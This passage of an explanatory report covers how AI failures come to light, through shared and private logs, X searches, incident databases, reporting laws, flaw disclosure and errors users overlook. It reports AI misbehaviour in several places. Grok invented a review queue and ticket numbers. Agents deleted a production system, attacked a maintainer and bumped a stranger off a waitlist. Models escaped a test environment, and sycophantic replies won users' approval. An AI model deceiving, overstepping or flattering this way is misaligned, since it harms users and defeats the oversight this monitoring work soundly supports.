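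### Volunteers, private copies and outside researchers

Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by asking users to share their conversations, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Suppose 10% of conversations are about health, and 5% of these contain a failure, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 1.4%. If users share 20% of the health conversations and 60% of the others, the failure rate in the shared conversations is 1.1%.

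A developer that knows the true proportion of health conversations can give the shared ones more weight. That corrects the estimate only if the health conversations that people share fail as often as those they keep private. People may be willing to share a question about a cold but not one about an abortion.

Users can also keep their own logs, which the developer's deletion rules do not affect. The programmer who documented Claude Code's decline in 2026 could do so because of private backups. But people who save thousands of session files tend to be heavy users with technical skills, so their logs are weak evidence about someone who asks a chatbot one question about a parking fine. Public collections of donated chats have a different bias. Anthropic found that one of them, WildChat, contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic.

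Controlled access lets outside researchers study a developer's own data. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic used Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to run analyses for METR and for groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers chose the questions and were free to publish unflattering findings, but they saw only a description of each cluster of conversations and its size.

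The researchers could not check the results against the Claude conversations, so they first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read every conversation. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

Before releasing the results, Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users. They identified none, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will also make rare failures harder to find.

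For the pilot, Anthropic chose three groups it already knew and trusted, which left out researchers whose questions it might not have welcomed. All the conversations came from people on Free, Pro and Max plans, and the Claude Code users had also agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The pilot included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so it could not reveal failures in products that other companies build on Claude.

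## Social media, news coverage and official incident reports

When users post a conversation online, the developer, journalists, researchers and regulators can all read it without using the developer's logs, but users post only some kinds of failure.

### Which failures spread

A failure spreads most easily if it fits in a screenshot, other people can reproduce it, and it is funny or shocking. The flattery that drew public complaints about GPT-4o met all of these conditions, but many failures do not:

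| Failure | Fits in a screenshot | Others can reproduce it | Funny or shocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Yes | Yes, with almost any bad idea | Yes |
| Claude's misrouted requests, August 2025 | Sometimes | Rarely, because it depends on the server | No |
| Claude Code's lower default effort, March 2026 | No, it shows over long sessions | Only by comparison with earlier work | No |
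| Wrong deadline for a parking appeal | Yes, but it looks correct | Perhaps | No |

Small differences in a post's appeal can greatly change how far it spreads. Suppose 200 people see each share of a post. If one viewer in 100 shares it again, each share leads to two more, and the tenth round alone brings 1,024 shares. If only one viewer in 400 does, each share leads to half a share on average, and the post gets about two shares in all.

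People also keep many failures to themselves. Few would post a conversation about an illness or a debt, and programmers are often not allowed to publish their employer's code. Long deceptions are also hard to show. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a case in which the chatbot Grok told a user for months that suggested edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, were in a review queue. The queue did not exist, and Grok invented ticket numbers and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours. Any one of those replies would have looked like ordinary customer service.

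An embarrassing failure may still become public if somebody else has a reason to check the output. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, added 148 entries between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) puts 19 of them in a group that includes invented citations in court filings and errors in policy papers and journalism. A law firm doesn't want to publicize an invented precedent, but judges and opposing lawyers look precedents up. When a chatbot answers a question about a parking fine, nobody else has the job of checking the answer.

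### Grok's public replies

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when users mention its account. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One was about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). In July, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Around the end of the year, users found that it would edit photos of real women to remove their clothes.

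| Failure | Start | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| "White genocide" replies | May 14, 2025, about 3:15 AM Pacific time | The replies stop the same day; xAI explains on the night of May 15 | Hours until they stop; under two days until the explanation |
| Praise of Hitler | July 7, 2025, about 11 PM Pacific time | xAI temporarily disables the bot | 16 hours |
| Sexualised edits of photos | Late December 2025 | xAI limits image generation on X to paying users on January 9, 2026, and announces a broader block on January 14 | About two weeks until the first limit |

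The 2025 times are measured from the change that caused each fault, so the lag from the first bad reply may have been shorter. OpenAI took about three days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery, and Claude Code ran with a lower default effort for 34 days.

Public replies are only part of the explanation. Both of the 2025 faults began suddenly and produced lurid text. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* called the May episode a "sometimes hilarious glitch". Both were also quick to undo because of how they began. The May fault came from a change to the system prompt. The July fault came from an update that brought back outdated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In the image case, everyone could see the problem within days, and the delay came from xAI's decision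 about what to do.

xAI's own monitoring did not obviously help. After the May episode the company promised round-the-clock monitoring to catch anomalies early, as Gonzales reported in eWeek, yet less than two months later the July update ran for 16 hours. It is also not always clear which fault a public reply belongs to. Soon after the May episode, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible.

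Some public errors are no easier to notice than private ones. The AI Incident Database lists two cases from March 2026. In one, Grok reportedly called a real video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. In the other, Grok and Google's Gemini reportedly attributed a photo of a graveyard in Minab, Iran, to an unrelated disaster. Thousands of people can read such a reply without noticing the error, because they would need separate evidence about the image or video.

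### Searching X for misbehaviour

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, built a system that looks for relevant posts whether or not they go viral. They were interested in scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and in "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned. An agent that openly deletes files against its user's instructions can therefore count. The search covered October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026, and had four steps:

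1. The software collected posts on X that mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. There were 3,391,950.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. This left 183,420, or 5.4%.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot for which a mundane explanation was less plausible than a scheming-related one. It gave 895 posts at least a 5.
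4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, mostly with software, and checked 14 viral incidents by hand. This left 698 incidents.

The final count depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold by one point would leave 182. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

Two experts rated 52 posts to test the scoring. Their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their consensus had a kappa of 0.77. Claude's higher kappa doesn't show that it is a better judge than the experts, because a consensus is less erratic than either person's ratings. The test covered only the third step, so it is unknown how many relevant posts the search terms or the cheap model missed.

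How well a post can be verified depends on its form. A link to a shared chat opens a copy on the developer's site, which the user cannot alter, but such links cover only chatbot conversations. A screenshot can show what an agent did on someone's computer, but it is easy to fake. Claude's scoring instructions were to mark down jokes, promotions and unclear context, and to assume a mundane error when in doubt. The researchers looked further into some incidents but did not contact every poster, and they accept that some reports may be false. Even a genuine transcript may leave out instructions that the user gave earlier.

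The incident that scored 8 had unusually good evidence, whereas for many others the only witness is the person who posted the screenshot. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no instruction to do anything like this.

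Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the second step rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about scheming therefore cannot easily explain the whole rise. But several new agents came out in those months, and if people gave agents five times as much work, incidents would rise fivefold even if the models behaved exactly as before. Only developers and deployers have the total number of agent sessions, which is needed to tell heavier use from worse behavior.

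The severe cases are also hard to interpret. In one, Claude Code ran a command that deleted a production system with two and a half years of student submissions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that a misunderstood instruction could explain such a deletion as well as a hidden goal could. Bordoloi, writing for Sify, objected that the study relied on its language to make a case that its data should have made. The criticism is somewhat fair when applied to the word "scheming", but the deletion was a failure whatever the explanation, and the developer would want to know about it.

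The centre now runs the search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with money from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Observatory counted 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year to that point, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) describes one case in which an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to get its user a place. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment, and the news may have prompted more people to post.

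The observatory considers its figures an undercount because it relies on people reporting on X. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the year's cases. A nurse or a tenant who encounters the same behaviour may not recognise it or may not use X. AI companies hold far more evidence than they publish. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September.

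Searching social media for failures helps developers mainly because it is fast. They can see a post within minutes, and it usually includes a transcript. One widely shared incident, on the coding platform Replit, became public on X and led the company to change its agent.

### Lists built from the news

The older incident collections depend on journalists. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that no law required companies to report AI incidents, so the database's founders started with links from two researchers and searched Google for similar cases, reading the first three pages of results. It advises readers to treat the entries as "public incidents", not as all known incidents.

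AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* shows that the numbering has reached 1697. Editors now add cases as they find them, so the entries depend on where the editors look. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because fake election videos there led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs.

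Incidents can take months or years to enter the database. On January 30, 2026, Grok attempted to reveal faces that officials had blacked out in photos from the Epstein files, but the incident was not added until at least May. Another entry in the same batch covers a wrongful arrest from June 2021.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that needs much less human work. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Two OpenAI models, a small one and then a larger one, classify each AI-related event as an incident (it caused harm), a hazard (it could plausibly have caused harm) or neither. The larger model also classifies the articles one by one, and the majority classification is used. A third model writes a summary and compares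 it with the ten most similar entries to avoid duplicates.

The monitor collects articles for four days after an event. It is likely to record later articles as a separate event, so it may count a failure twice if a lawsuit brings it back into the news. A single entry can also cover many cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers the news about Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study of nearly 700 cases, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers more than 300 cases in July.

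In December 2026, the OECD listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, more than eleven times the highest number in the AI Incident Database. The gap exists partly because the OECD includes hazards, and automation probably explains much of the rest.

News counts measure coverage as well as failure. If 1,000 failures occur every month and the share that newspapers cover rises from 1% to 2%, the count rises from 10 a month to 20 even though the number of failures hasn't changed. Coverage does shift in this way. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, others a shrinking one, and others come and go. Coverage may also depend on who is writing, so *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares articles from six countries and from American outlets with different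 politics. Newspapers are unlikely to report minor harms to one person, such as a missed parking appeal.

A third well-known source, the AI Incident Tracker at MIT, uses language models to classify the entries in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity, so it is not a separate list of incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity had a kappa of only 0.31, so a trend in "severe" incidents partly depends on who, or which model, rated them.

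### Estimating what is on no list

The formula that estimates a total from what two log reviewers found also works on two lists of incidents. Biologists use it to count fish and call it capture-recapture. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 are on both. The first list then contains 20% of the second. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, there are 1,000:

200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

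Together the lists contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither. Chance alone gives the estimated total a standard error of about 150, and so a 95% range of roughly 700 to 1,300.

Lists that draw on the same news give too low a total, just as two reviewers with the same blind spots do. Suppose there really are 1,000 incidents, newspapers cover 250 of them, and both lists draw only on newspapers. If each list picks its cases at random from those 250, they will share about 200 × 150 / 250 = 120, and the estimate will be:

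200 × 150 / 120 = 250

The method correctly estimated how many incidents the newspapers covered but missed the other 750. Adding the MIT tracker as one of the lists would be even worse, because every incident on it comes from the AI Incident Database.

Lists with different specialities cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their incidents. An estimate from those two lists would be far too high, partly because theirs draws on programmers' posts and the database draws on news about scams and fake videos. Failed matches also inflate the estimate. If the two lists in the example describe ten of their 30 shared incidents so differently that nobody recognises them as the same, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

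### What developers must report

A legal duty to report could reveal failures that never reach the news. The main rules in Europe and the United States are:

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national authority | Serious incidents | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed, for most systems until December 2027 |
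| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
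| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. The Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as carrying systemic risk, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California defines frontier models as those whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. A voluntary EU code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, for incident reports that the Act requires "without undue delay".

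The wrong parking deadline would not trigger a report under any of these rules. A general chatbot that answers a question about a fine is not normally a high-risk system. The EU's rule for general-purpose models could apply to the model behind it, but losing a parking appeal is not serious harm to property. A lawyer might argue that the answer infringed the user's right to a remedy, but an authority would be unlikely to agree. California's and New York's laws are even less relevant, because they concern dangers such as stolen model weights and loss of control.

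Even a fatal error might not count as an incident. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose for a medicine and the user dies. Under the EU's rules, the death is a serious incident if the model led to it, even indirectly. SB 53 would not cover it. That law covers deaths from loss of control over a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

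SB 53 covers deception without injury only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Few of the incidents Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected would qualify, since most involved an agent misleading its user or ignoring an instruction.

The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident. If the user who got the wrong dose recovers at home and never connects the illness with the chatbot, no deadline begins. To help developers learn of more incidents, the EU's Act requires companies that use a high-risk system to tell its provider about serious incidents, but this rule also depends on somebody recognising one.

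### Lessons from medicine and aviation

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades and have measured how many cases they miss. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reports with the number of reactions found by closer surveillance. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The figure was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their collection with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients as well as doctors report side effects. Reports can be useful even when most cases go unreported, because a cluster of the same rare symptom stands out. But drug regulators can also compare reports with the number of prescriptions, and doctors know which drug their patient took, while someone harmed by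 bad advice may not know which model gave it, or that a model was involved.

American aviation combines compulsory reports of accidents with a confidential system for reporting mistakes and near misses. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash, but their company had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), removed names and shared the lessons. If a pilot reports within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for accidents or crimes. NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. The system also depends on pilots noticing their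 near misses, and they have both the training and a strong personal reason to do so. A comparable system for AI would suit engineers at the companies that develop and deploy models better than ordinary users, who often don't know that an answer nearly caused a disaster.

### Flaw reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers can find errors that no user has noticed. For example, a researcher could ask a chatbot for the parking appeal deadline in 500 cities and compare the answers with the official rules. If 25 were wrong, the researcher could send the developer a list of those errors with the correct answers. In 2023, a team found that ChatGPT sometimes printed text from its training data when told to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

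Software companies have long invited outsiders to report security holes, often for a reward. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI developers should do the same for a much wider range of flaws. The paper makes three proposals. Researchers should use a standard report that states which system and version they tested, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy it violates. Developers should run disclosure programmes with rules for acceptable testing, and promise not to sue or ban people who follow the rules. A shared coordination centre should pass reports to every company that a flaw may affect, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

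The third proposal addresses a gap that practitioners also described to NIST. Rao and colleagues report that incident information is poorly shared, which they list among the problems affecting every kind of monitoring, and they note repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor incidents. For example, a company that builds a tax assistant on someone else's model is unlikely to learn that a rival's customers found the same fault last month.

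One objection to all such schemes is the work they create. Somebody has to read each report, reproduce the flaw and answer the sender, and AI has made plausible reports very easy to write. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their reward scheme after a stream of worthless AI-written reports. A large developer can hire staff to handle reports or use a model to sort them, but a small deployer might spend more time on reports than on repairs. A standard form with reproducible steps helps, because a reviewer can run the steps before reading the argument.

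Legal exposure may be the harder problem. A flaw report shows that the developer knew about a fault, and people who sue over a death can ask a court to order its release. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to collect less information. Legal deadlines also start when a company discovers a fault, so a company that searches hard takes on more duties than one that does not. Anthropic's false police tip became a public embarrassment only because the company found it and told the police, who then criticised the delay. Aviation regulators address this by waiving some penalties in exchange for reports, but AI developers usually fear private lawsuits most, and a regulator cannot waive those.

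SB 53 offers a narrower protection by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. This makes it safer for developers to write frankly, but keeps the details from other developers whose models may have the same fault. Those developers will have to rely mostly on anonymised annual summaries, which California is due to start producing in 2027.

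## Errors that users do not notice

Complaints, screenshots and legal reports all begin with somebody recognising a failure, and usually only the person who asked a chatbot a question reads its answer. That person often lacks the knowledge to judge the answer, as when someone asks for the deadline for appealing a parking fine because they don't know it.

### Why people miss an error

Checking an answer usually takes longer than getting it. Suppose the fine is $60, and the user thinks there is a 2% chance that the answer is wrong and will cost her the appeal. Checking is then worth $1.20 to her on average, which hardly justifies ten minutes on the city's website. In general, checking pays only if:

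p × L > c

Here p is the chance of an error as the user sees it, L is the loss that checking would prevent, and c is the effort of checking. The user's decision not to check is sensible, but if 10,000 people make the same decision about a deadline that is wrong, none of them finds out in time.

At work, someone other than the user often bears the loss from an error. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Checking can also take up the time the tool saved.

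Better models make people less watchful. Suppose a model gets 20% of answers wrong, users check half of all answers, and a check always finds the error. Unnoticed errors then make up 10% of answers. A later model gets only 4% wrong, so users check just one answer in ten, and unnoticed errors fall to 3.6% of answers. Users are much better off, but the share of errors that go unnoticed has risen from 50% to 90%, and the developer hears about a smaller share of them.

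People also judge an answer by how it sounds, and a model can write "28 days" just as fluently when the true figure is 14. Knowing that models make such errors gives people little protection. Axios mentions a book about AI and truth that contained invented or misattributed quotes, and a reporter covering AI who was out of a job after publishing quotes a model had made up.

Sometimes a model states only correct facts but answers a different question from the one the user asked. For example, a user asks how long she has to appeal a fine, and the model gives the deadline for paying it at a reduced rate. She may not notice the error even if she looks up the date, because the city's website lists the same one.

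### A count from 100,000 conversations

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof tried to measure how often users do not react to failures. They used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

Language models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each tagged every conversation with signals, such as a factual error, a missed intention or a correction by the user. The models had worked out the list of signals with guidance from the researchers. Opus 4.6 then used the tags to decide whether there was a failure and whether the user had reacted to it. A failure counted as visible if the user corrected it, complained or repeated the request. A conversation was labelled "mixed" if the user reacted to some problems and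 missed others.

The models found failures in 63% of the conversations:

| Label | Share of failures | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 79% | About 50,000 |
| Visible | 12% | About 7,600 |
| Mixed | 9% | About 5,700 |

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types, three of which are by far the most common. In a "walkaway", the user leaves without getting what they came for. In a "silent mismatch", the model gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask. In a "confidence trap", the model confidently states something false and the user accepts it. The less common types include conversations that drift off topic, repeat without progress or contradict themselves.

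Walkaways are the weakest part of the count. Someone who closes the window after an incomplete answer may believe it, may have noticed the gap and gone to a search engine, or may have had all they needed. The log looks the same in each case. Annotators' agreement on which conversations were walkaways had a kappa of 0.81 when they worked from the tags, but only 0.16, barely better than chance, when they had just the transcript. The label therefore seems to depend heavily on the tags. Many people also notice a bad answer and say nothing, so an invisible failure is not always unnoticed.

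Conversation length also matters. A user who sends one message and gets one reply has no later message in which to object, so a failure there is invisible almost by definition. Across all conversations, 79% of failures were invisible, compared with 50% in conversations with more than one exchange. If all the failures in single exchanges were invisible, those exchanges would account for about 58% of the failures in the sample.

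The replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 single prompts from the collection. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the newer models, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The fall is encouraging, though Opus 4.6 was judging its own replies and those of comparable models, and may have missed errors that it would make itself. The finding that most failures were still invisible means much less, because no user saw the new replies or could have reacted to them.

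The tags from this rerun suggest that unstated assumptions and unrequested additions last longer than drifting off topic. Sonnet 4.6 never drifted off topic, while the original replies did in 3.7% of cases. But it still made an unstated assumption about what the user wanted in 10.0% of cases, down from 15.8%, and gave more than the user asked for in 27.9%, up from 17.2%. Users are unlikely to complain about a reasonable guess at what they meant, even when it is wrong.

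Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, a company in this field, so they have a commercial interest in the problem being large. They have published their data and code, so others can test the labels. For now, it seems safe to say that at least half of the failures in these chats drew no reaction. The 79% figure applies only to one collection of mostly short conversations with old models.

### Who catches errors

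Practice with chatbots changes which failures people react to. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how skilfully users worked with the chatbot in about 21,000 WildChat conversations. The least skilled users had failures in 24% of their conversations, and 86% of these were invisible. The most skilled users had failures in 64%, and 22% of these were invisible. The most skilled users also attempted harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled.

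Skilled users catch more errors because they run into more, but they do not necessarily miss fewer in total. About 19% of their failures were mixed, meaning they had overlooked something in those too. Counting mixed failures together with those that drew no reaction, about 26% of skilled users' conversations contained a failure they hadn't reacted to, compared with 21% for the least skilled.

The comparison is partly circular because the skill rating and the failure label came from the same transcript. Users who question answers and ask for changes are rated as skilled, and the same behaviour makes failures visible. Potts and Sudhof found that skill still predicted visibility after they controlled for conversation length and task difficulty, but that does not remove the overlap. Even so, a developer that learns from users' corrections learns mostly from practised users. Those corrections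 reveal few of the failures in beginners' conversations, and beginners far outnumber experts in this sample.

### How much depends on the subject

An error is more likely to come to light when checking is cheap and somebody has a reason to do it:

| Task | Usual check | Who has a reason to make it | What survives the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Run the code | The user | Security holes and mistakes in rare cases |
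| Court filings | Look up the cited cases | The other side and the judge | Real cases that do not support the argument |
| Health advice | See a doctor | The user, if still worried | False reassurance |
| News summaries | Read the original reports | Hardly anyone | Outdated facts and wrong attributions |

In Potts and Sudhof's 100,000 conversations, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Users notice when a program crashes, but a program that runs may still contain an error that goes undetected until particular conditions arise, such as a rent miscalculation that appears only in February of a leap year.

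#### Court filings

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. They had tried to check the citations by asking ChatGPT. The airline they were suing could not find the cases. When the court asked for them, the lawyers stood by the citations and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000.

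*AI Hallucination Cases*, by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It included 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly number is falling, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

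Invented citations are about the easiest legal error to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million on record. It can't be used to check whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for, which takes a careful reader. Hicks also cites research by Harvey, a company that makes legal AI, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case would notice such errors, and a client who loses because of a needless concession will probably blame the judge.

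Some lawyers do not check their citations even after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that one of his citations was invented, promised it wouldn't happen again, and then cited more invented cases.

#### Health advice

Patients have no opposing side to check what a chatbot tells them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment to test how well people use such advice. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical cases and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home, list possible causes, and choose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all of which are now old. A fourth group could use anything else, and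 mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversation with participants, they did so only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot. All four groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and most of their choices were wrong.

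Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One received a reply recommending emergency care and the other a reply recommending rest in a dark room, and neither could see the other's reply.

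A developer that reviewed these logs would have been too optimistic, because the logs did not record the decisions participants made afterwards. The model mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, and a reviewer might well have marked those replies as good.

The participants were acting out cases, and real patients may describe their own symptoms better. Newer models may also ask better questions, but the recent evidence on them is mixed and comes from written cases with no human users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but chose the right level of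 urgency in only 45.5% of cases overall.

Users are much more likely to discover that a model's medical advice was too cautious than that it was falsely reassuring. Someone who rushes to hospital with a harmless headache learns within hours that the advice was too cautious, but someone who stays at home with a dangerous one may get worse days later, or recover and never know how great the risk was. User feedback will therefore contain many more reports of needless alarm than of false reassurance, and a developer that follows it could make the model less cautious than it should be.

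#### News summaries

Readers rarely compare a news summary with the reports behind it, so the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. An earlier BBC test found significant problems in 51% of answers, but it covered only one broadcaster, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

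Broadcasters compete with chatbots for readers and may judge them strictly. The answers also date from the first half of 2025, several generations of models ago. The test still shows how much can be wrong with answers that ordinary readers accept. The journalist who wrote the original story would easily spot a wrong attribution that looks normal to everyone else.

### Answers that people prefer

Sycophancy is a worse problem for the developer than errors users merely overlook, because users rate sycophantic answers higher. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. When given Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

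Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a reply that took their side or one that told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
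| Belief in being right | Up 62% and 43% | Up 25% |
| Willingness to make amends | Down 28% and 21% | Down 10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In the live chats, they were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described it as objective or fair. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not make it less persuasive.

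The comparison exaggerates the preference somewhat, because few people would enjoy talking to the model that was compared with the flattering one. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the instructions for the live chats. For eight rounds, the other model treated the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The study had no neutral model, partly because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. It also measured what people intended, mostly straight after one conversation, and not what they later did.

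Still, the effect works against every route that relies on users' opinions. Users are unlikely to complain about being told that they were right. They also can't look up an official answer, as they could for a parking deadline, and the person who could best point out the error is usually the other party to the quarrel, who never sees the chat. The ratings and A/B tests behind the GPT-4o release of April 2025 had the same weakness.

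### What remains when complaints stop

Suppose a developer has 1,000 failures in the proportions that Potts and Sudhof found, so 790 are invisible, 120 visible and 90 mixed. Its engineers work mainly from what users react to. They fix 90% of the visible and mixed failures and, by luck or through general improvements, 10% of the invisible ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and mixed | 210 | 21 |
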